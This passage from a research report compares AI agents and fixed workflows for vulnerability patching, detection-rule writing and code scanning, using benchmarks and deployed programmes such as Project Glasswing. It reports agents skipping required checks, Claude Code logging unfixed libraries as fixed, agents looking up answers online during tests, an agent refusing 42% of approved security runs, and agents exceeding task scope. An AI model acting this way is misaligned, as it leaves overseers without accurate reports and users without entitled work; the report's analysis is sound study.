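- Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, was closest to a pure fixed workflow. It passed each flaw along a chain of four agents, which analysed the cause, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and reviewed any failure. Its designers avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they expected cheaper ones to cope with small, well-defined tasks.
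- RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, gave the model as much freedom as possible. It could even patch a suspected flaw that it had not managed to trigger. Because such patches were risky, the system held them back for at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if its earlier patches had done well.

Atlantis scored 392.8 points, Buttercup 219.4 and RoboDuck 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to which systems kept running, so the scores are not a straightforward comparison of the three designs. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. The likely trigger was a version of the network analyser Wireshark that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled.

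RoboDuck would have come second without its 16.3-point accuracy penalty. Only 31.7% of its patch submissions were correct, largely because of bursts of bad submissions on a few projects, while most systems managed more than 75%. The most model-led of the three systems and the most scripted one finished about level. The penalty decided their order, and a full disk probably held both back.

Fixed code can also skip work without anyone noticing. Atlantis did nothing on any of the challenges drawn from Apache POI, a Java library for Office files, yet it kept signalling that it was running, so a supervisor who watched only that signal would have thought the work was under way. Those challenges held 7 of the 63 flaws.

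### The same systems on PatchBench

Shen and colleagues later ran the three systems on PatchBench, where a patch must stop a range of related crashes and keep the program's valid behaviour. They replaced the systems' original models with current ones, so the comparison is mostly of the software around the model. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| System | Model | Limit per task | Original crash stopped | Solved | Share of crash-stopping patches that solved the task |
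|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | 97.2% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | 98.1% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | $20 | 92.0% | 48.4% | 53% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | 72.3% | 42.7% | 59% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | 46.5% | 29.6% | 64% |

Atlantis had four times the budget of the other systems because it runs on four machines at once, each with its own $5 limit. Unspent money couldn't be moved between machines, and Atlantis ran out of money on 11.7% of tasks, more often than any other system. Its score is therefore not directly comparable with the rest, but the larger total budget makes its lower result harder to blame on a lack of money. Budget probably wasn't the main problem, since a higher limit barely improved Codex's score.

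Shen and colleagues blame part of Atlantis's result on its age. Its patching agents date from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. Those models planned poorly, so the designers did much of the planning for them. One agent, Martian, can change only one function per patch. Another, MultiRetrieval, must write out all its changes again in a fixed template at every attempt. A weak model may need such limits, but they make a strong one use up its budget on repetition and prevent it from tracing a problem through the code.

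Buttercup and RoboDuck mostly failed for more ordinary reasons. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup's search component couldn't find the relevant code, and the system produced no patch. RoboDuck ends the run if a patch doesn't apply cleanly and it has no other patch on record. The last column of the table shows that when Buttercup or RoboDuck did stop the crash, the patch was about as likely to be fully correct as one from Codex. This suggests that much of the gap arose before there was a patch to judge, but it doesn't prove that the systems patch equally well, because those may have been the easier tasks.

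RoboDuck also lets the model give up when it isn't confident. PatchBench counts giving up as a failure, the same as a wrong patch. On the tour site, an agent that stopped and reported that it couldn't find the cause would be far more useful than one that closed the case with a bad fix.

So PatchBench is good evidence against these particular systems in 2026, and weak evidence against procedure in general. RoboDuck came last, and it is the least scripted of the three. Codex and OpenHands were not working without a procedure either, because every agent received the same written steps for investigating, fixing and verifying the flaw. What the results do show is that a workflow can become a handicap when its designers' assumptions about models go out of date. (Gifts from OpenAI, which makes Codex, helped fund the research, but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 also beat all three systems, at 56.8%.)

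There are hints that fixed workflows used to help more. Shen and colleagues, citing the competition review, report that 16% to 38% of the patches from Atlantis and Claude Code were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Claude Code's share was about 38% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 16% is presumably Atlantis's. But Atlantis, unlike Claude Code, had to find the flaws before it could patch them, and it may have found the easier ones.

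### Free agents inside a fixed loop

That figure for Claude Code comes from *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) by Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC. The team tested ten combinations of agent and model on the 63 crashes from the competition's final. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot, the kind of agent that was overtaking the team's own system. They ran with their default settings and models available in February 2026.

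Each agent could explore the code freely, but a fixed program applied its patch, compiled the project, ran the existing tests and replayed the crash. If any step failed, the agent got the error output and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Members of the team then read all 630 patches.

The best combinations of model and agent correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), up from 33 for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, which usually changed the result by only a few patches. Running a model in its own maker's agent didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did better in Copilot than in Claude Code. Luo and colleagues found a much larger difference between harnesses on library upgrades. The difference may be smaller here because Team Atlanta's loop gave every agent the same checks and feedback, which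 would hide differences in how well the agents check their own work. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of two or three patches could be chance.

The fixed loop could catch only the errors its checks covered. Even for the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed were wrong. For example, a variant of the Log4j flaw let attackers abuse a feature that looks up data at remote addresses. Many agents restricted the feature to certain protocols, but the correct fix was to turn it off.

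Team Atlanta then added a step in which a model compared the passing patches from several agents and chose one, without being told which were correct. Choosing among three patches worked best on average and did at least as well as the best single agent. Using more than three cost more without reliably improving the result. The agents hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from the change in procedure.

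Team Atlanta's experience of the competition also supports a mixture. The team concluded that AI alone wasn't enough and that conventional program analysis remained essential, though making it work on large projects took a lot of engineering. The team's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* describes models that explored the code freely and understood a bug correctly but could still write the wrong patch.

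In all of these tests, the agent gets one known crash at a time. A security team often starts with a whole codebase and thousands of possible flaws, and the case for a fixed workflow may be stronger there. Cloudflare argues from its own practice that a generic coding agent can't do this job, because it pursues one hypothesis at a time and runs out of context after covering a small part of the code. The company recommends a staged pipeline in which one model looks for flaws and a different one checks them. Its account is not a controlled comparison, but a program that tracks which files still need checking solves a problem that a more capable model may not.

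### Giving an agent one step at a time

None of the patching tests records whether the agent followed the procedure, but *One Step at a Time* does so for business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and verifying companies. In some runs, the agent's instructions contained the whole procedure. In others, a server released each step only after the agent reported finishing the previous one. The content was the same in both, and each step named the exact tool to use.

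Four models with publicly available weights made 15,475 runs. The paper counts a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. The last two columns of the table show the change, in percentage points, when steps came one at a time.

| Model | Followed, whole procedure at once | Followed, one step at a time | Correct answers | Correct answers with the procedure followed |
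|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 | −1.7 |

Every model followed the procedure more often when it saw one step at a time. The smallest model benefited most, apparently because it could carry out individual steps but lost track of them in a long document. The three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers this way, partly because they took fewer of the shortcuts that had happened to produce correct answers. When agents had to verify a company and saw the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the required checks. That share fell to between 0% and 8% when agents saw one step at a time.

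A security team should probably accept that trade, because a correct guess that a server is clean is no substitute for the forensic check.

However, the measure counts an agent as following a procedure if it uses half of the expected tools, which would be too lenient for patching, where the missing half might include the backup and the tests. When the researchers required every expected tool, the benefit reversed for two models, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. They caution that the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task requires, so the strict figures are also uncertain. The server also accepted the agent's report that a step was done. Pasiunaite and colleagues found Claude Code recording vulnerable libraries as fixed when they weren't, so a server that releases the deployment step should check the test results directly.

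Showing agents one step at a time reduced accuracy most on tasks where the right path depends on later steps. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points on classifying videos, which involves branching decisions, and rose by 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure. Incident response also branches a lot, and an agent that sees only the current step can't plan for what a later one will need.

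An agent that reliably follows procedures will also follow a bad one. The researchers excluded a set of tasks on inspecting warehouse packages because its barcode tool was broken and following the procedure gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Agents that saw the whole procedure scored better because they avoided the tool. The customer service procedure listed the conditions for escalating a case before those for resolving it, so agents escalated cases they should have closed. The record of each step made that mistake easy to find, and a second agent reordered the rules in under a minute. Such corrections may have slightly favoured the step-by-step method, because the researchers made them using records that only its runs produced, and on the same tasks they later used for scoring.

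The extra calls also made step-by-step runs between 2.1 and 2.9 times as expensive.

### Threat hunting and detection rules

Two studies comparing structured and freer work on security tasks reach opposite conclusions, but in both, the favoured method also had access to more information.

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, tested models on 30 tasks that follow an investigation from identifying the attacker to recommending a response. In the standardised version, the model chooses which tasks to do at each stage, but each task has set operations, such as extracting names from a log or retrieving a security advisory. They compared this version with three common prompting methods, which supply examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or ask the model to explore several lines of reasoning.

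The standardised version scored highest with all 11 models on all five response-stage tasks. With GPT-5.1, its pass rate for patch code was 88.7%, compared with 77.6% for the best alternative. For recommending a response plan, the score rose only from 90.5% to 92.7%. The gains were largest on tasks that depended on earlier results, such as reconstructing the order of events in an attack.

Much of this may come from looking things up. In one example, GPT-5.1 had to plan a response to the LockBit ransomware. With an ordinary prompt, it gave generic advice about isolating machines and checking backups. In the standardised version, it retrieved a US government alert about LockBit and recommended offline backups and measures against the group's frequent threats to publish stolen data as well. A general-purpose agent with a search tool might have found the same alert. The experiment didn't include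 such an agent, so it shows that set steps and retrieval work better than an ordinary prompt, which is a weaker baseline than Codex.

*AVDA* (Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, did include an agent. It examined the writing of detection rules, which are programs that check a company's logs and raise an alert if there are signs of an attack. The researchers asked AI for new versions of 92 rules already in use and scored each from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the human-written original.

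| Method | What the model did | Average score | Typical text processed, relative to a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Wrote the rule from a description | 0.375 | 1 |
| Sequential | Received three similar rules, then wrote its own | 0.388 | About 2 times |
| Agentic | Chose its own searches until ready to write | 0.447 | About 80 times |

The agent did best on average, and the five highest-scoring combinations of model and method were all agentic. But on some platforms the agent could look up which fields the logs contain, and the fixed sequence had no such step. Adding a lookup step to the fixed sequence might have narrowed the gap at a small fraction of the cost. The agent's scores also varied more from rule to rule.

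The agent's freedom mainly improved the parts of a rule that depend on looking things up. 43.4% of the agent's rules used the right data source, compared with 31.7% across all methods. The logic matched the original rule about 18% of the time in both cases. Only 10.7% of the agent's rules excluded harmless events as well as the original did. On the tour site, a rule that detects mass downloads of pupil lists has to ignore the contractor's nightly backup, or staff will get a false alarm every night and soon stop reading the alerts. The agent can't learn about the backup from a general description of the attack.

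Bulut and colleagues did not run the rules, so a rule with a low score may sometimes be different but still work. Security practitioners also rated how much work 22 of the rules still needed, and the scores agreed reasonably well with their ratings.

Together with the patching results, this suggests setting the order of steps in advance but letting the agent decide how to carry out each one. The agent needs that freedom to follow unexpected leads when it looks for a root cause or the right log table, but there is no benefit in letting it choose whether to run the tests before deployment.

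### What an attack score leaves out

Claims about the strongest models are often based on how well they attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, roughly 31% to 83%. Still, completing the attack even once shows that an agent can carry a long, difficult task through to the end.

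The 60% completion rate on the 32-step attack doesn't translate directly into a success rate for procedures. If the 32 steps were independent and allowed one try each, finishing 60% of runs would require about 98.4% success per step, and an agent with that rate would complete the tour site's seven steps without error 89% of the time. But an attacker can usually retry a failed step or find another way in, and only the end result counts. In a patching procedure, an agent that installs the patch before taking the backup can't go back and take the backup first.

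The two jobs also end at different points. Suppose an agent tests the tour site's upload page by placing a PHP script on the server and running it. This would count as success in an attack score. Under a security procedure, the agent would also have to record which file it uploaded and when, remove it, and confirm that the server was back to its earlier state. If the script revealed a password for the contractor's backup server, the agent would have to stop, because that server belongs to someone else. On a practice network, using the password would probably be the next step towards a higher score.

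Attack skill helps an agent confirm flaws and test patches, but it also lets the agent do more damage if it ignores the scope.

BountyBench comes closer to covering both jobs. As Menders describes it, the benchmark asks agents to detect, exploit and patch flaws on the same 25 systems, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. It can therefore show whether a good attacker is also good at patching. Success at these tasks does not establish whether the agent kept a record, restored what it had changed or stayed within its instructions.

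None of the studies discussed so far scores attack skill and adherence to a security procedure on the same tasks, so it is unknown whether models that attack better also follow procedures better. The MAC-Bench results suggest that task success alone is a poor guide to whether an agent followed the procedure. A practice network could test both at once if the organisers added a server that the agent must not touch, required the agent to log every change and undo those changes at the end, and published the two scores side by side.

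## Scanning and remediation in deployed programmes

Organisations already use agents on software that people depend on, and a few publish counts of what the agents found and what happened next. These counts can show an agent's precision but not its recall, and they rarely show whether a second scan would find the same flaws. Tests with known answers are better for measuring recall and repeatability. In most of these tests, agents miss many flaws, and they often report different ones from one run to the next.

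### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software as part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations in the project also scan their own code with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work on a dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

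| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates (every distinct crash or suspected flaw) | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 629 |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. Before a reviewed report reaches them, one of six security firms reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes the report.

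The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but under a generous definition. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic also accepts that a firm may sometimes be wrong, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although a slow one. The programme prioritises severe findings for review, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample, and the rate may differ for the roughly 31,600 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed.

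The table doesn't follow one group of findings from top to bottom. Of the 5,087 reports, about 63% went to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and these reports may include false alarms. The other 1,862 reports went out after review, equal to 31% of the 6,009 confirmed findings. Dividing all the reports by the confirmed findings would give a misleading 85%. Some of the remaining confirmed findings are duplicates, and Anthropic says that many others are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

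A flaw is "patched upstream" once the maintainers have released a fix, even if nobody has installed it. For example, the PHP flaws were patched upstream when the developers released their fixes on 21 October, though the tour site was still running the old version. The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reported findings and less than 2% of the candidates. The 12% is more useful, since maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

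The total number of reports was lower in November than in October because Anthropic had found that many were duplicates of its other reports and stopped counting them. Some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same bug twice. Spotting duplicates is part of triage, so the procedure failed even though each report may have described a real flaw.

### Objections from VulnCheck and Bruce Schneier

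Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings. While a flaw is secret, its entry shows a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the hash. This makes it hard to rewrite a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the finding was correct.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard nearly five months into the project. The dashboard gave 421 patched findings and the ledger only 202. The ledger also had 247 entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate, more than it had fixes, which made him doubt the 91.4% true positive rate Anthropic was claiming at the time.

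The second inference is weak. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when it edits the details, because the edited version gets a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic also counts duplicates as real when it calculates its true positive rate. The missing patches are harder to explain. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to help with the ledger and didn't review it enough.

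His figures on severity are more worrying. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports a similar gap for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. So about three in ten of the real flaws were less severe than the model had rated them. Someone using the model's ratings to decide what to fix first would often have chosen the wrong flaw, and the true positive rate does not measure this problem.

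Garrity also notes that Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to the project's Daniel Stenberg, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five reports on one project are too few to disprove a rate based on thousands, but they suggest that maintainers may apply a stricter standard than the reviewing firms. Delay is also a problem, as the maintainers of various projects had already patched 18 of the published findings by the time Anthropic reported them.

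The security writer Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote in June that Anthropic was finding many vulnerabilities but almost none had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. There is an ordinary reason to withhold them, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Anthropic now releases the details of a finding once its disclosure window has closed, so outsiders can check those findings, but they still can't check most of the total.

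### Why there are so few patches

Anthropic says that the programme can move only as fast as humans can triage and review the candidates. This explains why so few candidates have reached maintainers, but not why maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 findings they received.

As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic gave three reasons why the number wasn't higher. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication. Anthropic was probably missing some patches released without an announcement. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw.

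By November the programme was much older, but many of the reports may still have been recent. Garrity counted about 2,300 findings in the ledger, which Anthropic had updated in late August, that had been reported and not withdrawn. If that count was close to complete, more than half of the 5,087 reports made by November were less than ten weeks old. However, the ledger listed fewer than half of the patches on the dashboard, so it may have been missing reports too. It would be better to count how many of the reports sent in one month had a fix 90 days later, but the dashboard's totals don't allow this.

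The figures show that the backlog is growing. Between Garrity's analysis and November, the number of candidates rose from 26,153 to 37,966 and the number of patches from 421 to 629. Both rose by a little under half, but the number of candidates without a patch grew by about 11,600.

Organisations that scan their own code fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer. That is probably right, but Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws those customers left unpatched or how good the patches were. In tests, many patches that stop the known attack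 are still wrong.

Careful reports from small teams also face delays. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported 23 new flaws in Android apps in *MobileCybench*, of which maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched 7. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug bounty programmes, including curl's, to a backlog of reports.

So the low share of patches mainly reflects how much time has passed and how much work maintainers can absorb. Agents still add to that work. If about half of the reports that Claude rates as severe aren't, a maintainer has to work out which ones are. Cloudflare found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words such as "possibly" far outnumber the solid ones. Cloudflare considers Mythos Preview a clear improvement, but a person still has to take time to dismiss each speculative report.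 On an open-source project, this is often the same person who writes the patches.

### Codex Security, from threat model to patch

OpenAI's Codex Security, formerly called Aardvark, handles other parts of the security procedure as well as searching for flaws. Once a team connects a GitHub repository, the agent reads the code and drafts a threat model describing what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The team can edit this draft. For the tour site, someone could add the contractor's nightly backup if they noticed it was missing.

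The agent then searches for flaws, guided by the threat model, and ranks them by their likely effect on this particular system. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation, it works through the repository one commit, or saved set of changes, at a time. It tests likely flaws in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no harm, before showing them to the team. If the team has set up a running copy of its project there, the agent can attack that copy and may produce a working proof of concept. Finally, it proposes a patch, which a person reviews in GitHub.

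If a user changes the severity of a finding, the agent can use the correction to revise the threat model for later scans. This could fix the kind of overrating that Garrity found, at least for one team's code. But a wrong correction could also carry over into later scans, and an error in the threat model affects both the search and the ranking. OpenAI describes testing the flaw in the sandbox but doesn't mention testing the patch there. The team still has to deploy the patch.

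When OpenAI released the tool more widely, it said that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the trial period, and that the rate of findings with overstated severity had fallen by more than 90%. These are the company's figures for its own product, and it didn't publish the starting rates. Halving the false positive rate could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%, and developers would still waste far more time on false alarms in the first case.

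OpenAI also reported that in 30 days the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI presents the low rate of critical findings, under 0.1% of commits, as a sign that the tool produces little noise, but a scanner that missed most critical flaws would also have a low rate.

### Scans of code with known flaws

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tests scanners on open-source projects whose flaws its researchers have already identified. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) gives the results from June.

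| Method | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, running Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, running Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

About two-thirds of the reports described real flaws under every method, but in the first three rows the scanner missed roughly nine flaws in ten. A team that looked only at the reports would have thought well of all four methods.

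Semgrep's explanation is that models are good at judging whether code is exploitable but bad at deciding where to look. A web application accepts requests at many addresses, called endpoints, and a model working alone overlooked up to 90% of them. Semgrep's product first lists the endpoints with static analysis, which examines code by fixed rules without running it, and then gives them to the model one at a time. The same model found three and a half times as many flaws this way, though it still missed more than half.

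Semgrep ran this test, and its own product won. It did make the comparison fairer by improving the competing models' prompts until their recall roughly doubled. A team with a worse prompt could therefore expect recall well below 12%.

Precision seems to have improved a lot in a year. In Semgrep's 2025 study, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, only 14% of Claude Code's reports and 18% of Codex's described real vulnerabilities. Claude Code did best on flaws like the tour site's booking-number bug, but even there only 13 of its 59 reports were correct. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different code and prompts, but the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

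Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured much higher recall in *HoF-Bench*. They work for AISLE, a security company, and tested ten small, cheap models on 95 published flaws that AISLE's own AI system had found. Over four passes, the best model found 65 of them (68%). But for each flaw, the researchers told the model which one to seven files to examine, which removed the task that Semgrep's models did worst. The set is also probably easier than one found by people, because an AI system had already found every flaw in it.

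Detection rates varied widely by programming language. Given a short briefing on the code, the middle-ranking model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. Nine of the eleven flaws that no model found were in C. Simecek and colleagues suspect that flaws in C often depend on events spread across many function calls, which would put the evidence outside the files the model was reading.

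University researchers in Berlin, who had no product to sell, ran a smaller test in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models the code of four WordPress plugins, which are written in PHP like the tour site. Each plugin had one known flaw that counted towards the score. Across five prompts, each run three times, Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw 63% of the time, while the weakest model, Qwen 3.5, found it 35% of the time. Telling the models what type of flaw to look for generally helped. No model found the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, an image gallery plugin, under any prompt. In early trials some agents looked up the published vulnerability reports online, so the researchers added an instruction not to browse.

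MobileCybench, whose lead author also led BountyBench, has the newest models of any of these tests. Five agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to write working attacks on 13 Android apps. Hidden checks then tested for specific damage, such as a malicious app changing the phone's recorded location. Together the agents found 19 of the 24 flaws on the reference list, and the best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 14. These results probably overstate the share of the apps' flaws that the agents found, because the list includes flaws that were unknown until the agents found them.

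Zhang and colleagues also found that Claude Code with Opus 5 refused in 42% of its runs, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers' access for security work. A procedure that requires a proof of concept would often have stalled at that step, though a refusal, unlike an overlooked flaw, is visible.

### Repeated scans of the same code

Snyk (2026) tested repeatability by running five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications, and compared the results with 44 findings from its own static analyser. Of the 158 model findings that matched the analyser's, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. The models' other 161 findings were far less consistent, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five.

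Two of Snyk's examples show why a team can't simply trust the findings that recur and ignore the rest. One application had a function that looked like a database query but only printed its input, and the models reported a nonexistent database injection flaw there in all 25 runs. In another application, the models reported an injection flaw in all 25 runs that was probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed. On that second application, which was also the largest, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting gave perfectly stable results but missed every path traversal flaw on the list (these flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder).

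Because the reference list came from Snyk's own product, these figures measure agreement with that product. The accompanying paper, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), warns against using them as a general ranking of scanners.

Models could also be consistent but wrong in the Berlin test. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result in all three runs for 95% of prompt and plugin combinations, more than any other model, but it also had the most combinations in which it never found the flaw. The two Qwen models were consistent for only half of the combinations.

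Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used a larger and more realistic target, a production codebase whose flaws weren't public. They ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice. Across the combinations, the average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together. Two runs with no flaws in common would still average 50%, so these figures make the runs look more consistent than they were. Between 35% and 83% of all the flaws found by a combination appeared in both of its runs.

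Together, the runs found 265 confirmed flaws. No single combination found more than 60.4% of these in its two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one model. The true recall may be lower, because the code could contain flaws that every run missed.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tried giving models a more detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions connect. This raised a severity-weighted score by 86% for a small model, Gemma 4, but by only 2% for GPT-5.5. In Semgrep's test, by contrast, help from static analysis more than tripled a top model's recall. GPT-5.5 probably gained less because Galea Curmi and Wilde's harness had already chosen the files for it to read, so it needed less help deciding where to look.

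Stronger models still give different results from run to run. The security company Tenable tested Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing, and Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings differed by up to 30% between runs.

A fixed workflow seems to help agents find flaws consistently. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that examines every function in its target set, whereas a general-purpose agent picks functions that seem promising. On average, the system found the same confirmed flaw again in more than 85% of repeated runs, compared with under 60% for agents running Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. It also raised more false alarms, which the paper attributes to examining more code.

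Running a scanner several times and merging the results is a simpler remedy. In HoF-Bench, four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass did. One pass from each of four models found 68 on average, slightly more than the 65 from four passes of the best model. Merging also adds triage work. Simecek and colleagues counted between three and four separate findings for every known flaw a model found, though some of the extra findings may have been real flaws. Merging does not help with flaws that all the models miss.

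Unstable results also make a repeat scan a poor way to verify a patch. If an agent reports the tour site's download flaw, writes a patch that doesn't work, and scans again, the second scan may miss the flaw and the agent may then record it as fixed. Replaying the proof of concept avoids this particular mistake.

### Comparison with static analysers

A static analyser normally gives the same output for the same code and rules, so an agency can show an auditor exactly what it checked. But it may find fewer flaws than a language model. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects containing 676 flaws and 120 decoys. On a score that weights recall much more heavily than precision, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7 and Semgrep, the best rule-based analyser, scored 17.7.

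A scanner from Kolega.Dev, where Pellew and Raza work, got the top score of 73.0. With precision and recall weighted equally, Sonnet came first with 60.9 and Kolega.Dev's scanner got 52.4. The projects were built for teaching and competitions, so write-ups of their flaws may have been in the models' training data. This may be one reason Sonnet did so much better here than newer models did in Semgrep's test.

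Static analysers have bugs of their own. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing of Static Application Security* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to rewrite a program in controlled ways and checks whether an analyser's report changes as it should. The method exposed 66 faults in six analysers, and the developers have confirmed or fixed 32. An analyser with such a fault will make the same mistake in every scan until someone corrects it, so consistent results are not necessarily accurate.

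Models and analysers tend to miss different things. In Snyk's test, models were good at finding familiar, obvious flaws but sometimes reported only one instance of a repeated mistake, while the analyser listed every instance. On the tour site, a model might report the missing ownership check on the download page and leave out the edit page. But most rule-based analysers have no rule that ties a booking to a particular teacher, so they could easily miss both. It therefore makes sense to use the two together, and Semgrep's results suggest having the analyser list the places to check before the model judges each one.

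### From a released patch to a fixed system

Once a patch is released, organisations still have to install it, and they were already becoming slower and less thorough at this before Mythos Preview existed. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers what organisations did in 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

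SC Media puts the number of organisations at 13,000. The security company Qualys contributed an analysis of more than a billion anonymised remediation records from four years of reports (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, the median flaw had no complete fix, so the 43-day figure presumably covers only the flaws that they finished fixing. An agency that compares 43 days with the three-day federal limit would therefore probably underestimate the delay, because many flaws take much longer to fix or stay open.

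More newly discovered vulnerabilities could make these figures worse. Daniel Bechenea of Pentest-Tools points out in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that customers don't install patches any faster when vendors produce them faster. He thinks AI tools can help by matching patches to the affected systems and picking out the most urgent ones. Verizon's published figures don't separate organisations that use agents for this work from those that don't, so they don't show whether agents shorten the 43 days.

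## Case reports of agents that exceeded a task's limits

An agent that installs patches needs access to live servers, and an agent that confirms flaws has to attack a system. It can replay an exploit against a practice copy of the tour site as a test, but running the same commands against another agency's server would be a break-in. Every step of a security procedure therefore has a scope, the systems and actions that the task authorises, even if nobody wrote it down. The scope covers which folders the agent may scan, which copy it may attack and which server it may change.

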